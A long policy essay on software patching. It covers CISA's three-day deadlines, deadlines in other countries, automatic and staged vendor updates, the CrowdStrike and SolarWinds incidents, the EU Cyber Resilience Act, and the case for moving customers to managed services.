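Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA and now works for runZero, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch within three days. He also expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. This is compatible with CISA's figure of 1%, because an agency with 500,000 unpatched instances would still have 5,000 with three-day deadlines, and those could come from many flaws that attackers began using in different weeks.

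The law firm Wiley Rein calls CISA's patching deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It notes that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, and worries that people will treat the deadlines as a standard for every organisation. Agencies that have severe difficulty installing a patch are supposed to contact CISA.

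Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports both this explanation and severe cuts to the agencies' budgets and staff. CISA has offered to help analyse evidence of break-ins, but agency staff still have to install the patches.

A three-day deadline also leaves little time for testing, and is far shorter than the 10- or 30-day wait in Beattie and colleagues' 2002 model. An agency can at least catch the obvious failures by patching a few servers on the first day and the rest on the third.

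Agencies had until 9 August 2026 to update their procedures and have until 7 December to start meeting the time limits. There seems to be no public count of how many are ready. The number that met the October PHP deadline would be a useful early sign, but it is also unknown.

Cloud providers face a clearer penalty. FedRAMP brought its new rules forward from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 to match the directive. Providers that are not ready can keep their approval until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and all agencies will be told about the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the approval of any service that does not follow the rules. It does allow some flexibility in how providers deal with a flaw, such as blocking access from the internet while they prepare the full fix.

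### Is three days soon enough?

Action1, which sells patching software, argues in its *CISA BOD 26-04* that even 72 hours may be too long. If a working exploit appears half a day after the fix and every agency waits until the third day to patch, all of their servers will be vulnerable when the attacks begin. The deadline also cannot prevent the first attacks on a KEV-listed flaw, because CISA lists flaws only after it has evidence of exploitation.

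Most of the exposure comes after the first two weeks, though. On Qualys' survival curve for 2024–25, machines stayed unpatched for an average of about 70 days in the first year after a KEV listing, and only about 10 of those days fell in the first two weeks. If everyone had met a 14-day deadline, average exposure would have fallen by about 60 days per machine. A three-day deadline would have cut it by about 67. Getting the slowest organisations to meet the old deadline would therefore reduce exposure far more than getting everyone who already met it to patch by day three. The extra seven days or so matter more if attackers reach nearly every vulnerable server within days, because a late patch does not remove attackers who are already inside.

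The shorter deadline also requires agencies to check for break-ins, which helps with this problem. But when a flaw is not yet in the catalogue, agencies must patch it and are not required to check for break-ins, even if attackers have been using the flaw unnoticed.

The Windows flaws behind WannaCry show how much a KEV listing can shorten a patching deadline. On an internal hospital computer in March 2017, the worst of them would have counted as automatable and as giving total control, but the computer was not exposed. Without a listing, CISA's table would have allowed 60 days to patch. The fix came out on 14 March, so the deadline would have been 13 May, the day after WannaCry struck. If CISA had listed the flaws after the exploit leaked on 14 April, the limit would have dropped to three days, but CISA would first have needed reliable evidence of an attack.

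### Meeting the deadline on paper

An organisation can meet a patching deadline and still be vulnerable. An auditor who checked only the version number would have passed Alpine Linux's GitLab server after its upgrade on 22 October, even though the server was still open to attack.

Inventory mistakes can also produce the wrong deadline. If an agency believes a public server is internal, it may give itself 60 days to fix a flaw that it should fix in three days. The directive requires agencies to identify exposed systems continuously, but they have 180 days to set up a process.

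Securin, a security company, objects that CISA's table treats each flaw separately, although attackers combine them. In its example, an attacker uses a flaw in a public IBM web server to get into a network, then uses a Windows flaw to take over the accounts that control the network. Neither flaw is in the KEV catalogue, so neither would count as urgent on its own. The table would still give the exposed server a deadline of 60 days or less, but the fix for the internal Windows flaw might have to wait for an upgrade. CISA itself cited such combinations as a reason for the 2021 directive.

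### Orders, rebates and taxes

August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, examined mandatory patching when each unpatched system endangers the others, as it does when a worm spreads. In their model, patching costs money, and a customer patches only if the expected loss from an attack is greater than that cost:

chance of attack × share of customers unpatched × share of value lost × value of the software > cost of patching

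Suppose the chance of attack would be 50% if nobody patched, an attack destroys 30% of the software's value, and patching costs $6,000. If 40% of customers are unpatched, only those who value the software at more than $100,000 will patch. If the unpatched share falls to 20%, the threshold rises to $200,000. Each customer who patches makes the others safer, which gives them less reason to patch.

Requiring everybody to patch would solve this problem, but it would impose the full cost of patching on customers who gain little from the software, and some would stop using it. August and Tunca found that when the security risk and the cost of patching commercial software were both high, a rebate for customers who patch was better than a mandate for society as a whole and for the vendor's profits. When either was low, letting customers decide was best. For free software, a tax on use usually worked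 best because it discouraged users who gained little from the software and were least likely to patch.

The model gives a good reason not to assume that an order to patch is the best remedy, but it only partly fits today's server attacks. Attackers can find and exploit a company's server directly, whether or not other companies have patched theirs. The company bears much of the resulting loss, so it already has a reason to patch. Intervention may still be justified when others bear the loss, such as patients whose operations a hospital has to cancel. The model also treats patching as a yes-or-no choice, so it cannot show whether a deadline should be three days or 14.

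Some cyber insurers use a financial incentive of this kind, paying a smaller share of a claim the longer the customer left the exploited flaw unpatched.

### Deadlines in other countries

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a warning about AI in May 2026 but set no new patching deadline. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. He advised them to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where possible and plan for more frequent patching. Some old systems might have to be retired if nobody could secure them. Computer Weekly quotes him predicting a "forced correction" across all types of software, including open source and software as a service.

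The NCSC had already suggested time limits for routine updates, along with advice to test updates and consider installing them in phases, according to The Stack. The shortest limits come from India's CERT-In, which published its guidance on 25 May 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's limits (2025) fall between those of the NCSC and CERT-In.

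| Authority | Most urgent cases | Other cases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, United States | 3 days | 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade | Binding on federal civilian agencies |
| CERT-In, India | 12 hours for known exploited flaws on internet-facing or vital systems | 1 to 5 days | Indicative |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | 48 hours | 2 weeks for common applications, 1 month for internal servers | Official guidance |
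| NCSC, Britain | 5 days for internet-facing systems, less when attacks are widespread | 1 week for operating systems and applications, 2 weeks for internal systems | Official guidance |

An organisation can meet India's 12-hour limit without patching if it contains the flaw, for example by isolating the server until it can be patched. Mondaq notes that no statutory rule-making power backs the guidance.

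AI may affect the Australian limits most. In high-threat environments, the 48-hour limit for internal servers applies if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists, whereas CISA's catalogue requires evidence of an attempted real-world attack. If AI makes working exploits easier to produce, many more flaws could meet the Australian condition without any increase in attacks, and administrators would have to rush to patch flaws that nobody was exploiting.

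Britain also sets a deadline through Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme that certifies only organisations that install fixes for high-risk and critical flaws within 14 days. Net Sec Group, which has carried out more than 800 assessments, reports in its *Cyber Essentials Plus Patching Failure Casebook, Six Patterns the Assessor Sees Routinely* that patching is the second most common source of recurring failures, after the control of user accounts. These organisations volunteered for inspection and generally knew the rule, so organisations that nobody inspects probably miss the deadline more often. However, the assessor scans the live systems, and a firm that fails must fix the problem before it can pass.

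## Should vendors install updates without waiting for the customer?

A deadline still leaves the customer to install the fix. There is a good case for vendors to install it by default on servers that anyone on the internet can reach, as long as customers can postpone or refuse. The case for taking away that choice is much weaker, because one faulty update could then stop thousands of organisations at once. Automatic updates clearly shorten patch lag on laptops and desktops, but nobody seems to have measured how much they shorten it on enterprise servers.

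### Four degrees of compulsion

| Approach | Example | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic by default | WordPress security releases | Switch off the updater |
| Automatic temporary mitigation | Emergency Mitigation service in Microsoft Exchange | Disable it for one server or the whole organisation |
| Postponement only | Windows on computers without an administrator | Pause updates for a few weeks |
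| Stops working when out of date | GitHub's self-hosted runner | Update, or do without it |

A self-hosted WordPress site normally checks WordPress.org twice a day for a new version and installs security releases by itself, so even neglected sites get them. In August 2025, WordPress (2025) sent new security certificates to every release line back to 4.7, which dates from 2016, although WordPress supported only the newest version.

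In July 2026, WordPress 7.0.2 fixed two flaws that attackers could combine. According to Elsner, a web agency, WordPress.org forced the update on affected sites because the flaws were so serious. Each site's own copy of WordPress installs the update, so a forced update presumably misses sites whose owners have completely disabled the updater.

A temporary mitigation blocks an attack without changing the vulnerable program, for example by rejecting web requests that match a certain pattern. In March 2021, Microsoft's antivirus software began protecting unpatched Exchange servers this way against one of the flaws that attackers were using. That September, Microsoft added a service to Exchange that applies mitigations automatically. The Record's *Microsoft adds novel feature to Exchange servers* (2021) reports that the service was on by default once a customer installed that month's update.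 Administrators can turn off automatic mitigation, as Microsoft's *Exchange emergency mitigation service* explains.

The service is most useful against zero-days. On 14 May 2026, Microsoft announced an Exchange flaw in *Addressing Exchange Server May 2026 vulnerability CVE-2026-42897* (2026). The flaw let attackers run code in a user's browser, and they were already exploiting it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *A Vulnerability in Microsoft Exchange Server Could Allow for Arbitrary Code Execution*. Microsoft released the fix on 9 June. Administrators had no patch to install for those 26 days, but a server with the service switched on could receive the mitigation automatically.

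Installing the June fix did not end the mitigation's side effects, because the mitigation stayed in place until an administrator removed it. Microsoft (2026) at first advised customers to keep it, then told them to remove it after installing the July update. Customers who followed that advice may have had the side effects for two months.

On computers that no administrator manages, Windows has long let users postpone updates but not refuse them. Users could pause updates for up to five weeks and then had to install them before pausing again. Server products with a similar rule are hard to find, probably because few companies would buy a server that restarts on the vendor's schedule.

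GitHub, which hosts source code, goes further with its self-hosted runner, a program that customers install on their own servers to run automated jobs. Customers can turn off automatic updates, but if they don't install a new release within 30 days, GitHub stops sending the runner jobs.

Since July 2026, Exchange servers without the June update have also stopped receiving new emergency mitigations. Microsoft changed the certificate it uses to sign mitigation files, and these servers reject files signed with the new one, though their mail keeps working. Owners of Exchange 2016 and 2019 could get the June update only through an extended support programme, which ran until October. The loss of mitigations seems to be a side effect of the new certificate. It would make little sense as a way of enforcing updates, since it takes protection away from neglected servers and leaves them running.

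### How much time do automatic updates save?

The best comparison comes from desktop software. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), followed 1,593 flaws in ten programs on 8.4 million Windows computers over five years. They compared versions that updated silently with versions that needed the user's help:

| Program | Days to patch half of the computers, silent updates | Days, manual updates |
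|---|---|---|
| All programs studied | 27 | 41 |
| Firefox | 20 | 26 |
| Adobe Reader | 62 | 97 |
| Adobe Flash | 107 | 158 |

If the unpatched share halves at a steady rate and an exploit appears half a day after the fix, shortening the halving time from 41 days to 27 cuts average exposure from about 59 days to 38. That is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the exposure remains.

The comparison is not controlled, because the silent versions were also the newer ones. Firefox, Reader and Flash introduced silent updates in 2012, near the end of the study. Who used the computer mattered at least as much as the update method. Half of the vulnerable computers with security analysis tools had the patch after 18 days, compared with 45 days for users in general.

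Even for Chrome, which had always updated automatically, patches took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. An earlier study of visits to Google's servers found that 97% of active Chrome browsers were running the new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to copies of Chrome that people had installed but rarely used.

Forgotten servers may be easier to update than forgotten browsers. A mail server that nobody has looked at for a year is usually still running and connected to the internet, so an automatic updater can reach it. If so, automatic updates would help most in the long tail of neglected servers, where most of the exposure is.

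Microsoft's own records were also encouraging. In a study of requests from 300 million Windows Update users, cited by Nappa and colleagues, 80% of users received a patch within 24 hours. The share of users who were fully up to date rose from under 5% to 90% after Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default. But the study left out computers with automatic updates disabled, as they often are in companies.

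Companies that automate updates usually slow the rollout on purpose. Windows Autopatch usually takes seven days to reach 90% of devices. During that week, administrators have time to notice a faulty patch, but attackers can also use the patch to find the flaw it fixes and exploit devices that haven't been updated.

WordPress sites don't wait that long for updates, but attackers can still reach them first. *Critical WordPress Vulnerability Exploited Immediately After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers began exploiting a critical WordPress flaw within hours of its disclosure. A site that checks for updates twice a day may take up to 12 hours to detect a fix. Attackers were also combining two new flaws by 21 July, according to *Experts warn millions of WordPress websites could be at risk* (Fadilpašić, 2026). These were apparently the two that WordPress had fixed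 four days earlier. There seems to be no public count of how many sites had updated by then, which would be the most useful evidence about forced updates on self-hosted servers.

### Updating in stages

Vendors can also limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. Suppose 100,000 servers accept automatic updates. The vendor might update 1,000 immediately, another 9,000 after four hours and the rest after 12 hours. If the update makes servers crash, the vendor will probably notice within four hours, before it reaches more than the first 1,000. If the update works, every server gets it in about 12 hours, roughly as long as the faster laboratory exploits took to appear.

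Xiao and colleagues argue that rollouts lasting several weeks no longer make sense when AI can build exploits in hours. That is a good argument for shorter stages, but some faults take longer to appear. An error in a payroll program may not show up until the end of the month, and a rollout fast enough to beat attackers would finish before then.

An updater also needs to be able to roll back to the previous version if the new one fails a check, such as answering a test request. This is easy if the update only changed program files, but much harder if it also reorganised a database. Rolling back restores the vulnerability, so the server then needs a temporary mitigation.

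Hot patching avoids some restarts. The updater loads a corrected function into the running program's memory and redirects calls from the old function to the new one. Microsoft issues some Windows fixes this way. But hot patching works poorly when a fix changes how the program arranges its data, because the data already in memory follows the old arrangement. Windows Server customers who use hot patching still have to restart about four times a year.

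### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its software on customers' Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not start properly or download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

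The file contained instructions for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once, even to customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program. If only 1% of the affected machines had received it in the first two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. The outage is therefore a strong argument against updating everyone at once without giving them a choice, but a weaker one against automatic updates in general.

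WordPress had a milder problem in March 2026, when it released versions 6.9.2 and 6.9.3 on the same day to fix ten security issues and a bug that affected how some sites loaded their templates. The next day WordPress (2026) found that some of the security fixes were incomplete and released 6.9.4. An administrator working by hand might have had to update three times in two days, while an automatic updater could deliver the corrections as quickly as the incomplete fixes.

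### Malicious updates

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations run themselves to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The company said that fewer than 18,000 of about 33,000 Orion customers had installed an affected version. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number.

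If SolarWinds had installed its updates automatically, nearly all 33,000 customers might have received the backdoor. Some customers escaped because they were slow to update. But investigators didn't find the backdoor until December 2020, about nine months after the first affected update, so a customer who tested each update for a month would probably have noticed nothing and installed it. Staged rollouts don't help much either, because a well-made backdoor doesn't crash anything. The vendor is better placed to prevent such attacks, for example by building each release on two separate systems and checking that the results match.

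An updater can also have vulnerabilities. *CISA Flags Exploited WordPress Core Upgrade Flaw* (Lojo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA confirmed attacks on an upgrade flaw in WordPress's core software.

### Servers that need an opt-out

Some servers have no internet connection, so the vendor cannot update them. Microsoft advises administrators of such Exchange servers to apply mitigations by hand with a separate tool. Outsiders cannot reach these servers directly either, so their owners can usually wait a little longer to patch.

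Customised installations are harder to update automatically. An update may break a plug-in the vendor has never seen, or it may install correctly but leave the server vulnerable, as a GitLab update did at Alpine Linux. An automatic updater might have made Alpine's team less likely to look for the problem.

Some systems also need approval for every change. The supplier of a medical scanner may have to check that a Windows update does not affect the scanner before a hospital can install it, and an automatic update could take the machine out of its approved configuration. Microsoft could give such suppliers fixes in advance so they could finish testing sooner. But then more people would know about each flaw before the release, and one of them might leak it.

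Customers like these need to be able to refuse updates, but an administrator may turn off the updater for one difficult week and never turn it back on. A vendor could make the opt-out expire after a few months unless somebody renews it, so that a forgotten server would start updating again.

### Who pays when an update breaks something?

Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta capped its liability at a small fraction of that amount. Such caps are common in software contracts, and they can leave the customer with nearly all of the loss. That is easier to defend when the customer decides when to install an update and can make a backup first than when the vendor decides.

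Making vendors pay for outages would give them a reason to test more carefully, but also to release fixes more slowly. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals and do not cover a company's lost business.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Where automatic security updates are applicable, a product must install them by default within an appropriate time. Users must be able to opt out easily and to postpone an update.

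Most enterprise servers probably fall outside even this requirement. The Act's recital 56 exempts products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, including those intended for professional networks, and especially those in critical and industrial environments, where an update could interfere with operations. A recital only guides how courts and regulators read the binding rules, but those rules include the words "where applicable", which leaves room for this exemption. The Act classes firewalls and VPN products as "important", which can mean stricter checks before sale, but the versions made for companies may well be exempt from the rule on automatic updates.

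Vendors of exempt products still have to tell users about vulnerabilities and provide fixes without delay. Security fixes must normally be free, which should help customers whose support contracts have expired, at least during the product's support period, which is normally five years or more. A vendor can charge for fixes to a tailor-made product if the business customer agrees, but according to *FAQs on the CRA*, guidance from the European Commission's staff, minor customisation of a widely sold business platform does not make it tailor-made.

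Vendors must also keep security fixes separate from new features where technically feasible. An update that changes less is less likely to break something, so this rule could make automatic updates safer for companies that choose them. If a customer opts out and never installs the fix, the Act does not hold the vendor responsible.

These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), written after the Commission published new guidance in July 2026, gives the same date. Products on the market before then are exempt unless the vendor substantially modifies them, so the rules may take years to reach the old servers that cause much of the problem. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

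The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and they cover older products too. Vendors must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Act's example of a severe incident is malicious code in a vendor's update channel, as in the SolarWinds attack.

### Faster releases

Vendors also control how often they release fixes. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mozilla recently moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait for the next release should fall from about 15 days to three or four. Mozilla's fixes are already public in its source code during that wait, so shortening it gives attackers less time to exploit the flaws before users get the fixes.

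With closed-source software, faster releases can increase the risk for customers who patch slowly. Suppose a vendor finishes a fix on the 1st of the month, and a customer installs updates on the 20th. Releasing the fix on the 14th gives attackers six days to study it before the customer installs it, while releasing it on the 3rd gives them 17. An early release still helps customers who install updates automatically. It also helps if somebody else has already found the flaw, which AI makes more likely. Microsoft compromises by releasing fixes monthly, with exceptions for the most critical flaws and those under attack.

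As researchers find more flaws, vendors also release more updates. WordPress issued two security releases, 7.0.2 and 7.0.3, within three weeks of each other. Elsner notes that AI-driven research uncovered some of the flaws they fixed. Administrators who have to approve every update by hand will find this pace hard to sustain.

### Keeping fixes private until release

An open-source project can prepare a security fix in a private copy of its code and publish it together with the finished update. This removes most of the vendor patch gap, but fewer people can test the fix beforehand, and the fix can still leak, as the PHP2Shell fix did.

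Projects that share code also need to coordinate their patch releases. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared, and the two patches came out a median of 11 days apart, with a maximum of 118 days. Between the two releases, attackers could study the first patch and attack the other program, whose users did not yet have a patch.

Researchers have proposed sending customers an encrypted update in advance and publishing the decryption key at a set time. Every connected server could then install the fix within minutes, before attackers had time to study it. The scheme would do little to protect a customer who waits for a maintenance window.

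The Cyber Resilience Act lets vendors delay publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to patch, if publication would do more harm than good. But attackers can still study the fix, as the AI models did in Anthropic's Firefox tests.

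## Should customers be moved to managed services?

Organisations that cannot patch internet-facing servers within days would usually be safer on a managed service, and there is a good case for encouraging them to move. The case for forcing everyone to move is weaker, because one mistake by a vendor can expose thousands of customers, and some organisations cannot use a managed service at all. Most of the current pressure to move comes from vendors, and faster exploitation is seldom their main reason for applying it.

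A customer may have to move because the vendor ends the self-hosted edition, because self-hosting gets too expensive or loses too many features, or because a regulator or insurer demands it.

### Vendors that stop selling self-hosted editions

Atlassian is ending Data Center, the self-hosted edition of its work tracker, Jira, and its shared-document tool, Confluence. New customers have been unable to buy Data Center licences since 30 March 2026, and existing customers can add licences until 30 March 2028. On 28 March 2029 the licences expire and the software becomes read-only. Atlassian will fix critical vulnerabilities until then, and longer for a few customers who negotiate an extension.

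According to Atlassian's *Data Center End of Life*, 99% of its customers are in its cloud or moving to it. Atlassian has more than 300,000 customers, so the other 1% is about 3,000, many of them probably hard to move. Only 75% of its regulated and enterprise customers are in the cloud or moving to it.

Atlassian's reasons for moving customers to managed services are mostly about new features, such as AI tools that work across a company's data. It also promises better security, but does not mention attackers using AI. Atlassian is keeping the self-hosted editions of Bitbucket, which stores source code, and Bamboo, which builds and tests it, because some customers need to manage their source code themselves. Those servers are at least as attractive to attackers as a Jira server, so security probably wasn't the deciding factor.

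Other vendors have restricted self-hosting without ending it. *Self-Hosted Deployment Maintenance Mode* announces that Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, will limit work on its self-hosted edition to maintenance and will offer a hosted edition with more capable agents. Retool, which makes software for building internal applications, now sells self-hosting to new customers only on its Enterprise plan. In a forum post, *Self Hosted docs now state Enterprise Only*, Retool explained that self-hosting carries "real infrastructure, security, and compliance weight".

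In April 2026, the scheduling company Cal.com closed the source code of its commercial product, giving AI as its main reason. FOSS Force (2026) describes the purpose as hiding the code where AI cannot find it. Customers can still host a free version called Cal.diy, but Particle.news' *Cal.com Closes Core Code, Releases MIT-Licensed Cal.diy Citing AI Security Risk* reports that Cal.diy lacks team management and enterprise login. Attackers can still read Cal.diy's code, and any flaw they find there may exist in the commercial product if the two share that code.

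Some vendors see self-hosting as a selling point. Inflectra, which makes software for managing development and testing, has promised to keep offering self-hosting to customers who need it.

### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft still sells self-hosted Exchange and SharePoint but has made them less attractive. Support for SharePoint Server 2016 and 2019 ended on 14 July 2026, according to Microsoft. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that the 2019 version got only seven years of support. Gossner (2026) lists SharePoint Server Subscription Edition, which customers also host themselves, as the replacement for both.

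Exchange also has a Subscription Edition, which requires customers to keep paying for Microsoft's maintenance plan or hold cloud subscriptions for every user and device. In mid-2025 Microsoft raised the price of its self-hosted server products by 10%, and of two bundles of access licences by 15% and 20%, but left cloud prices unchanged. Directions on Microsoft (2025) quotes its analyst Rob Helm, who saw the price rises, the end of old versions and poor support for the new Outlook as a single message to "get off Exchange Server".

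Customers who stay on self-hosted software are also losing features. Microsoft will retire Office Online Server, a separate program that lets people open Office files in a browser, on 31 December 2026. KBY Technologies' *Office Online Server Retires 31 December 2026* (2026) reports that SharePoint servers will lose browser editing, Exchange servers will lose attachment previews, and Microsoft offers no self-hosted replacement.

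Microsoft attributed the 2025 price rises to the cost of maintaining the products. In November 2026 it also began citing AI. *New Investments to Reduce On-Premises Security Risk* (2026) warns that AI helps less skilled attackers and shortens the time before exploitation, and advises customers to move work to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's managed service, "where possible". Microsoft earns money from such moves, but its own data support the warning. Many Exchange installations lack the current security update, and a substantial share run versions Microsoft no longer supports.

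The same post promises automatic updates for self-hosted servers in early 2027. EighTwOne's *Ignite 2026 Digest* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to cut the slowest customers' patch lag to roughly 30–45 days. If that works, moving to the cloud will reduce those customers' exposure by less than it would now.

### Does any government require it?

No government seems to require organisations in general to move to managed services. A 2021 US executive order directed federal agencies to speed up their move to secure cloud services, and Britain has told central government since 2013 to consider the cloud first. Neither policy covers private companies. CISA's 2026 directive sets patching deadlines but leaves agencies to decide where their software runs.

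Financial rules in the European Union partly discourage banks from moving to managed services. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. Regulators worry that too many banks depend on the same few cloud companies.

An insurer can make self-hosting more expensive by charging a higher premium for an old mail server, or it can refuse to cover the server. Cyber insurers do not generally seem to require customers to migrate, though their terms are often private.

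### The strongest security case

On 31 August 2026, somebody set a few hundred AI agents to work on PaperCut, a print-management program that schools and offices run on their own servers. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe how the agents built a test system, wrote exploits for two flaws made public four days earlier and collected a list of targets. The agents broke into their first victim within four hours. When the full campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

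The agents used a cheap open-weight model, so restricting the most advanced models would not have prevented the attack. Few schools could have been expected to patch in four days, since even Qualys' customers usually take longer. If a vendor had run the software for all these schools, it could have installed the fix before publishing it, as GitLab does.

Migration also protects customers against future N-days in the software they give up, and the benefit is greatest for neglected servers. A patching deadline helps only if the customer meets it every time, but a school that retires its server never has to patch it again.

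### Failures of managed services

In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's managed mail service. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft used to issue login tokens, which show that a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Exchange Online's checks let the group forge tokens for business and government accounts too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

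The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the breach and concluded in 2024 that it was "preventable and should never have occurred." It also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after one replacement contributed to a large outage. Microsoft had therefore delayed basic maintenance for fear of breaking a working system, a fear that also delays patching in hospitals.

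No customer could have prevented this breach by patching. The State Department discovered the breach because it paid for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mail access. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs, although Microsoft later made more of them available at no extra charge. The board found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

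In August 2025 attackers stole customer data through Drift, a chat tool for sales websites owned by Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, a managed service where companies keep sales and support records, and Drift held access tokens for those connections. The attackers stole the tokens and used them to download records. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected, including several security companies. The attackers then searched the records for passwords and keys that customers had typed into support requests.

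The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software, because it accepted the stolen tokens as genuine. The identity company Okta said it avoided a breach by accepting its tokens only from approved internet addresses. Customers of a managed service can therefore still reduce their risk, but they have to know which connections exist and restrict them.

A similar breach followed in June 2026 at Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that an attacker reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms, and that Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) counts at least five affected security companies. The confirmed number of victims is far smaller than Google's estimate for Drift.

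Breaches later in 2026 affected companies that provide services to other software companies. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have been stealing access tokens for AI services and using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. WorkOS provides login systems for other companies' products, so a serious breach there could affect people who have never heard of WorkOS. Rees, in *Data Breach Tracker*, reports that in November an attacker used an employee's GitHub account to put malicious code into the servers of 1Password, a password manager, and download some customers' account records.

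These cases show that moving to a managed service mainly removes the danger of unpatched servers. Stolen keys, tokens and employee accounts remain dangerous, especially when one of them gives access to many customers' data. The cases don't show that managed services are less secure overall, because Drift and Klue were added to a sales system and didn't replace a self-hosted server. A company that ran its own mail server could have used both.

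### Many separate exposures or one shared exposure

Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a server with an independent 5% chance of a break-in every year. They then move to one managed service, which has a 1% chance of a breach that reaches them all. These figures are invented.

| | 1,000 separate servers | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Average victims per year | 50 | 10 |
| Most common result | About 50 victims | None |
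| One year in 100 | About 67 victims or more | 1,000 victims |

The average organisation is five times safer after the move, but the worst year is about 15 times worse. A regulator might reasonably reject the move even if every customer would accept it. When one hospital loses its systems, others nearby can take its patients, but not if they all depend on the same service and it fails. The specialists who help victims recover would also have 1,000 clients at once.

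The table exaggerates the difference in two ways. Self-hosted servers fail together when they run the same software, as the PaperCut victims did, so the worst year on the left could be much worse than 67. And a breach of a shared service rarely reaches every customer. The review board found that Storm-0558's key could have opened essentially any Exchange Online account, but the group used it on 22 organisations. Storm-0558 was spying and chose its targets, while a ransomware gang with the same key might have attacked as many organisations as possible.

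Customers of a managed service also share its ordinary outages. Redmond (2026), in *Making On-Premises Servers More Secure*, notes that a Microsoft 365 outage in November gave a welcome argument to people who think they can run a more robust system themselves. Some can, but a small organisation whose only server fails on a Saturday may be without mail for longer than Microsoft's customers.

### Would a managed service fix as many flaws?

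*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that customers should be moved to managed services. It compares a vendor that sells on-premises software with one that runs its software as a service. Each vendor chooses when to release the software and what proportion of its defects to fix, in order to maximise profit. In the model, the service vendor releases earlier and with more defects, fixes a smaller proportion of them and makes a larger profit, even though it pays more of the cost when something goes wrong.

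The result depends on who pays for defects and on the vendor seeking profit. The model also describes a monopoly. A vendor with competitors might lose customers by releasing a poor product early, so the result could be weaker or disappear in a competitive market. It may apply best to a service that customers would find very hard to leave.

The model is about how many defects get fixed, not about patch lag. Suppose the self-hosted product has 100 flaws and the vendor fixes 80, while the managed version has 130 and the vendor fixes 91. These numbers are invented too. If all the fixes come out on the first day of the year, and the self-hosted customer takes 62 days on average to install each one, the totals for the year are:

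| | Self-hosted | Managed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws, before installation | 80 × 62 = 4,960 days | 0 |
| Flaws never fixed | 20 × 365 = 7,300 days | 39 × 365 = 14,235 days |
| Total | 12,260 days | 14,235 days |

The managed service has more days with an open flaw, but it could easily be safer. The self-hosted customer's 4,960 days are the most dangerous in the table, because the fixes show attackers where to look. Attackers would have to find the managed service's 39 unfixed flaws without a copy of the program. If AI gets good at finding flaws by probing a live service from outside, the managed service's larger number of unfixed flaws will matter more.

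In Choudhary and Zhang's model, a service vendor may leave fewer defects than is best for society once the cost of fixing them is counted, and they do not conclude that service vendors fix too little.

### Cost and lock-in

Atlassian acknowledges that its cloud costs more per user than Data Center, but argues that customers get more for the money. A fair comparison would also count the servers and administrators the customer no longer needs. A company with one overworked administrator may save little, because that person will still have other systems to look after. Some customers would pay for both versions during the move, though Atlassian offers credits and double licences to reduce that cost.

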